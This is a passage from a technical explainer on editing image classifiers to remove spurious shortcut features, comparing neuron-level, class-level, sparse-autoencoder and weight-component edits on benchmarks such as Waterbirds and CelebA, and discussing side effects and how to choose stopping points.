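Reducing the neurons' activations by 80% was no better than leaving them alone, probably because the new layer can multiply its weights for those neurons by five and recover the original signal. After a deletion, the layer could still recover the signal if other neurons carry the same information.

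### Editing one class at a time

Deleting a neuron affects every class that uses it. A neuron that detects jets of water may be a shortcut for "fireboat" but a good feature for "fountain". *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) therefore reduces the neuron's influence on the class with the shortcut and leaves the neuron active.

Their method starts from a class's mistakes. For each misclassified picture, it finds a small change in the last layer's activations that would produce the right answer, and it ranks the neurons by how often they are among the five most responsible. For each of the top neurons, it then generates a picture of what activates it within a given class. A person looks at these pictures and decides which neurons are spurious. For a Waterbirds classifier, the researchers looked at 30 of the 2,048 neurons and picked six, whose pictures showed water or forest.

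To edit the classifier, they retrain the last layer on the original data with an extra penalty. If neuron $k$ has activation $a_k$ and its weight for class $i$ is $\beta_{i,k}$, its influence on the probability of class $i$ relative to class $j$ depends on

$$a_k\,(\beta_{j,k} - \beta_{i,k})$$

Suppose a water neuron has a weight of 2 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird". If both weights become 0.5, the neuron adds the same amount to both scores and can no longer affect the choice between them. The penalty pushes the two weights toward the same value.

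Ju and colleagues compared this with a simpler penalty that shrinks the neuron's contribution to the class without accounting for the other classes. In each of five tests, every training picture of one class contained a particular object or setting, but none of its test pictures did. The last two columns of the table show the change in percentage points.

| Class and what accompanied it | Accuracy before | Simple shrinking | Ju and colleagues' edit |
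|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, with a chair | 49.35% | −2.74 | +12.37 |
| Cat, with a book | 67.61% | −4.09 | +2.65 |
| Bird, with sand | 58.51% | −6.53 | +19.27 |
| Dog, with water | 39.22% | +4.65 | +3.22 |
| Cat, with a keyboard | 54.53% | +7.66 | +23.29 |

Simple shrinking made the classifier worse in three of the five tests, even though the test pictures were exactly the ones shrinking was meant to help with. Presumably the neurons also carried information about the animals.

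Ju and colleagues' method produced a small gain on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.0% to 68.4%, or to 72.4% when they used the weaker class's accuracy to decide when to stop training. Average accuracy fell by at most about one point. DISC, which uses an additional set of concept images, reached 83.6% worst-group accuracy.

These figures are hard to compare with those for NeuronTune. JTT, a method that gives more weight to misclassified training images, scored 71.5% in Ju and colleagues' comparison and 86.7% in Zheng and colleagues'. Ordinary training on Waterbirds has also given worst-group accuracies of 62.6%, 66.0%, 72.6% and 74.9% in different studies. A difference of ten points between two papers may therefore come from the training settings.

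NeuroInspect can help where a description is too vague. In a flower species classifier, Ju and colleagues found a neuron that responded to the watermark on pictures of sweet peas, while MILAN's labels for the neurons they examined were abstract. Editing three neurons raised accuracy on the worst class from 33.33% to 58.33%. These percentages match 4 and 7 correct answers out of 12, so the gain may be based on very few pictures.

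SpuFix, from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), also edits one class at a time, but without retraining. It applies principal component analysis to the last layer's activations, weighted by their importance to a class, to find the combinations of neurons that vary most over that class's pictures. People look at example pictures for each combination and label the spurious combinations, and SpuFix removes the contribution of those combinations from the class score. Relabelling the training pictures of every affected class instead is described in the paper as infeasible. To transfer the labels to another classifier, SpuFix looks for matching combinations in that classifier's activations, so people don't have to label each new network from scratch.

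### Deleting directions instead of neurons

SpuFix edits combinations of neurons, which is also the idea behind edits with sparse autoencoders. In the earlier example with three neurons, grass had no neuron of its own. With an SAE that has a grass feature, an auditor can subtract only that feature's contribution. If $z_k$ is the feature's activation and $w_k$ its direction, the edited activations are

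$$v' = v - z_k\, w_k$$

For the grass picture, this changes the three activations from 0.6 each to zero. For the green car, they stay at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 if the grass feature is inactive there. Subtracting from the original activations also keeps the part of the signal that the SAE can't reproduce, but that part may contain some of the shortcut.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a standard test developed for language models. Researchers train a simple classifier to predict the spurious signal from the SAE features, then set the features that contribute most to its predictions to zero. They then measure how well this edit removes the bias from a second classifier trained on biased data. The test selects features using labelled examples of the signal, so nobody needs to describe them. For a shortcut like grass, the auditor would need pictures labelled for grass, and with those she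 could also try last-layer retraining. Results on text don't show how well the same edit would work on pictures, where one feature often covers both an object and its surroundings.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) comes closer to MILAN's edit, because a program selects what to delete from written descriptions. It splits weight matrices in the last four layers of a CLIP model into simple components:

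$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component reads one direction, $v_i$, and writes another, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The four layers have 4,096 components, and the method describes each with five concepts. GPT-5-mini, a language model, then rates from 1 to 5 how closely the concepts relate to background or location. The method sets $\sigma_i$ to zero for every component rated 3 or higher. The researchers applied this to CLIP on Waterbirds.

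A rating by a language model is more flexible than a search for three words, since it can recognise "marsh" and "shoreline" as backgrounds. With a fixed threshold, nobody has to choose the number of deletions by looking at test results. But the rating depends only on the description, so the method may delete components that have no effect on how CLIP classifies the birds. Removing background information would also probably make CLIP worse at other tasks, such as recognising places.

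### What else an edit can damage

Even a correctly identified spurious feature may be hard to remove cleanly. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, found that existing methods for removing concepts also remove part of the features that the task needs. Geometry gives one reason. Suppose that the network represents "water" and "waterbird" as directions of length one, $u$ and $m$, and that the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Removing everything along $u$ leaves

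$$m - (m \cdot u)\,u, \qquad \text{with length } \sqrt{1-0.6^2} = 0.8$$

so the bird signal loses a fifth of its strength. In biased data, an estimate of the water direction is likely to overlap with the bird direction, because most pictures with water also contain a waterbird. Holstege and colleagues reduce the problem by estimating both directions together and requiring them to be at right angles. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they report that this identifies the two concepts better than earlier methods and removes only the spurious one.

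An edit can also do harm even when it removes only the intended feature. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) analysed linear models with more weights than needed to fit the training data. They showed that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even if the feature occurs equally often with every label. Accuracy can fall much more for some groups than for others, and the model can become more sensitive to other spurious features. Without grass, for instance, a classifier of farm animals might rely more on fences. Their experiments with CelebA and a collection of toxic comments gave similar results for non-linear models. The auditor should therefore test the edited classifier on every group she can define, including groups unrelated to the removed shortcut.

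Deletion can also remove too little of the shortcut, as happened with redness in the skin-cancer classifier that Dreyer and colleagues edited. Deleting more neurons removes more of the shortcut but also does more damage to useful features, so someone has to decide how many to delete.

### Which pictures are needed to decide when to stop?

The best guide to which neurons to delete is a set of pictures in which the correlation fails, such as cows on beaches. The choice of pictures matters even without group labels. In NeuronTune, worst-group accuracy was 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA when Zheng and colleagues used the training pictures to find the neurons, but 92.2% and 83.1% when they used separate validation pictures. A classifier may have memorised its training pictures, so its mistakes on them reveal little about its shortcuts.

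If the auditor tries 300 stopping points and reports the best one, some of the gain will be due to chance. She could use half the pictures to choose the stopping point and the other half to test it, but the test will be imprecise for small groups. If the test half has 100 pictures of cows on beaches, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points, which is about the size of MILAN's whole gain. With 1,000 such pictures, the standard error would be 1.4 points.

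An auditor who has that many pictures can use some of them to retrain the last layer. In the Spawrious experiment, fitting 22 neurons on balanced data gave 86.5% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for MAIA's selection without balanced data. She should therefore compare any edit based on descriptions with retraining, and give both methods the same pictures.
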